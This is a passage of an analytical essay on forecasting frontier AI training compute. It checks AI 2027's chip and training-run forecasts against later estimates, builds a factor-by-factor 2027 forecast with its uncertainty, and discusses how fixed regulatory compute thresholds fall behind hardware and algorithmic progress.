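Slower growth in chip production would shorten the period further. At recent rates of sale, the world's stock will grow about 2.25-fold in 2026. If the two developers still quadrupled their compute every year, they would have 40% of the stock after 15 months and 80% after two and a half years, by the middle of 2028. They may not grow that fast. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold.

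Other customers have reserved much of the unused share under long contracts, so a developer that wants it may have to buy them out. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 shows that this can happen quickly, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic paid a large premium.

Once the headroom is gone, fourfold growth would require chip purchases to quadruple every year. Chips become roughly 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to triple each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and almost $10 trillion in 2029, approaching a tenth of the world's economic output. Epoch AI makes the more cautious claim that investment would have to more than double annually, but it also concludes that this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

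Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly when this happens. Even with constant spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years. For forecasters, the main consequence is that a developer's past growth rate will eventually stop being a reliable guide to its future growth. Over three years, growing fourfold a year multiplies a fleet by 64, while growing 2.25-fold a year multiplies it by about 11.

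### AI 2027's forecast against the record

The compute forecast of AI 2027, which Romeo Dean wrote in April 2025, is a good test of the whole method because it carries the calculation through to individual training runs. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it to grow 1.5-fold, so that the company's own compute would grow 3.4-fold. He then assumed what fraction of that compute would go to training, and an MFU of 40%. For a model in training from April 2026 to March 2027, his inputs give

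**38 million chips × 14% × 36% × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 40% × 31.5 million s ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP**

where 14% is the company's share of the world's compute and 36% is the share of the company's compute given to training. Dean rounds the result to 2 × 10²⁸. He treats OpenAI as the leading company for the purposes of the forecast, so its record is the natural comparison.

| Quantity | Forecast in April 2025 | Later estimate |
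|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100-equivalents | About 6.7 million |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | Above 45 million, at recent growth in sales |
| Leading company's compute around the end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.74 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion (OpenAI) |
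| Leading company's compute costs, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
| Main training run finished by May 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5 |
| Main training run finished by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Not published |

The hardware forecasts were very good, helped by a little luck. Dean overestimated the number of chips in 2024 and then underestimated growth in 2025, and the two errors partly cancelled out. But OpenAI's share of all chips sold did grow about 1.5-fold in 2025, from 5.8% to 8.7%, as he had assumed the leader's share would.

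The forecasts of training runs were much less accurate. The table's figure for GPT-4.5 is about a quarter of what Dean expected. It assumes 40% MFU and the midpoints of Denain and Wu's ranges for the number of chips and the length of the run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. A secret run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP is possible, but even David Sacks, who was arguing that frontier models are very large, put them at about 10²⁷ FLOP.

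Most of the error comes from the last factor in the chain. Dean assumed that 40% of the company's compute would go to training runs in 2024 and 2025, and he gave all of it to one model at a time. OpenAI's final training runs took about 7% of its compute spending in 2024. Dean allowed only 4% for research experiments for 2024, but experiments and unreleased models seem to have taken much of OpenAI's budget. His total for all research and training, about 65%, was much closer to the actual 74%.

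Dean had warned readers about this with labels that turned out to be accurate. He called his sections on chip production and distribution "uncertain but informed", and the section on how a company uses its compute "a best guess not an informed forecast".

### Nesov's ceiling of 10²⁸ FLOP

In 2025 Vladimir Nesov responded to Dean's forecast with a limit based on the hardware that would exist. He expected models trained by late 2026 to require at most about 10²⁸ FLOP with 16-bit numbers. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Blackwell systems contains roughly 500,000 chips, or 1.25 million H100-equivalents, which at 40% MFU could perform 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. Two gigawatts, the most he thought one developer might use, would double that to 7.8 × 10²⁷.

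By December 2026 no single site was that large. The ceiling for Colossus 2 is about a third of Nesov's, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would have needed two or three of the world's largest sites working together, or much more than 90 days.

The models that developers have described are much further below the ceiling. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of the ceiling. This is consistent with Nesov's forecast, which was only that runs would not be larger than 10²⁸. Such a ceiling assumes the biggest plausible site, good MFU and a run that gets every chip. Developers have many reasons to stay below it. Customers and experiments need the same chips, better algorithms can make a smaller run good enough, and a larger model costs more to serve.

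Nesov noted in his comment on backslashN's post that the largest models may still have used far more. He took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as the figure for Anthropic's Fable 5.0 and guessed 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a bigger model, whose pretraining Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. Both figures are guesses. He had previously expected 6 × 10²⁷ for a frontier model of 2027, and part of the reduction comes from assuming 16-bit instead of 8-bit training.

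If he is right, Anthropic's next large model will take at least 15 times as much compute as most of its 2026 releases, but only about a seventh of the ceiling he gave for late 2026. An analyst who used either the ceiling or the typical model to estimate the largest run would be far off.

### A forecast for 2027 with every factor

The alternative is to give every factor a range, including those that ceilings leave out. The table below does this for a leading developer's largest training run in mid-2027. It starts from the whole world's chips, so, unlike the chain for a single owner, it must include the developer's share of the chips in operation.

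| Factor | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, H100-equivalents | 57 million | 68 million | 104 million | 1.8 |
| Share powered | 65% | 80% | 90% | 1.4 |
| Developer's share of running chips | 10% | 15% | 25% | 2.5 |
| Busy share | 60% | 75% | 90% | 1.5 |
| Peak rate per H100-equivalent, FLOP/s | 0.7 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.9 |
| MFU | 10% | 20% | 40% | 4 |
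| Length of the run | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days | 2 |
| Share of the developer's work given to the run | 2% | 10% | 40% | 20 |
| **Training compute, FLOP** | **1.6 × 10²⁵** | **9.5 × 10²⁶** | **7.0 × 10²⁸** | **4,300** |

The values are judgements, but most have some supporting evidence. The stock grows from 20 million at the end of 2025 by a factor of 2, 2.25 or 3 a year. Delays of one to two quarters in switching chips on would leave roughly 65 to 80% of them powered, and the high value for this share allows for faster installation. OpenAI had about 11% of running chips at the end of 2025, and a leader's share will probably grow by 2027.

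The high value for the peak rate is for 8-bit training. The low value is for 16-bit training on a fleet that gets half of its H100-equivalents from Nvidia's Rubin chips, which are relatively slow with 16-bit numbers.

The high value for the share of the fleet given to the training run comes from AI 2027. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions, GPT-4.5 would have used about 16% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024. The low value allows for fleets that grow much faster than training runs, as OpenAI's did in 2025.

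Multiplying all the low values or all the high ones exaggerates the uncertainty, because eight factors are very unlikely to come out at the same extreme together. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the factors vary independently, a better approximation is

**ln(total spread) = √[(ln spread₁)² + (ln spread₂)² + … + (ln spread₈)²]**

where each factor's spread is its high value divided by its low one, and ln is the natural logarithm. The total spread falls from 4,300 to about 42. Centred on the middle estimate, the forecast runs from 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

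The share given to the run accounts for 64% of the uncertainty on this scale, MFU for 14%, and the world's stock of chips for less than 3%. The next table shows how much spread would remain if a forecaster knew one factor exactly.

| Factor known exactly | Remaining spread |
|---|---|
| None | 42 |
| World stock of chips | 40 |
| MFU | 32 |
| Share given to the run | 9 |

A perfect count of the world's chips would therefore barely improve the forecast. Even if the run's share were known, the forecast would still span almost a factor of ten, mostly because of uncertainty about MFU, the number format and the developer's share of the chips.

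The factors aren't fully independent. For example, developers that train with 8-bit numbers tend to get a lower MFU, and when the stock grows faster, more of it is still waiting for power. Both relationships would narrow the overall range a little. But the factors' own ranges could be too narrow, since the evidence for several of them comes from one or two companies. Neither problem is likely to change which factor matters most.

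Developers know what share of their compute went to their largest past training runs and can plan that share for future ones. Anthropic already publishes some figures on its compute allocation. If it and other developers regularly published this share, forecasters would gain far more than they would from better satellite images.

### A threshold that stays fixed for several years

By this forecast, the largest run of 2027 will almost certainly exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and very probably exceed 10²⁶, so a threshold at either level would still cover the biggest models. It is much harder to predict which other models a fixed threshold would cover after three or four years, because cheaper hardware and better algorithms have opposite effects.

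Cheaper hardware lets more developers train models above a given compute threshold. To perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% MFU, a developer needs 32,000 H100s or 8,000 Rubins with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers and the same MFU, about 1,800 Rubins, or 26 racks of 72, would be enough. If chips became 30% more cost-effective each year and rents followed, the cost of such a run would fall from about $185 million in October 2026 to about $84 million three years later. Rents rose in 2026, so the fall may come later, but the downward trend over several years is fairly clear. Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use a compute threshold must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 supports this.

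Better algorithms can bring capable models below regulatory compute thresholds by reducing the compute needed to train them. Nesov estimates that training methods that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given ability by about a factor of three. On his figures, a developer could now match Fable 5.0 with 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁶. One more improvement of the same size would bring that down to 3.3 × 10²⁵, well below California's threshold, and two would bring it to 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the EU's. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects that progress may speed up as AI takes on more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger.

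A legislature might try to solve this by tying the threshold to hardware growth. If a threshold of 10²⁶ rose 2.25-fold a year with the world's stock of chips, it would reach 1.1 × 10²⁷ after three years. That would limit the number of covered models, but it would exempt a model trained exactly like Fable 5.0, and any later model of similar ability that took less compute to train. Tying the threshold to the leading developers' fleets would raise it even faster, until their headroom ran out.

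No schedule written in advance can follow both trends, because nobody can forecast progress in algorithms as well as Dean forecast progress in chips. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators update compute thresholds as the technology changes and use other measures alongside them. In California, each change needs a new law. If the compute required for a given ability fell by two thirds a year, a threshold left unchanged for three years would end up 27 times too high for the models it was meant to cover.
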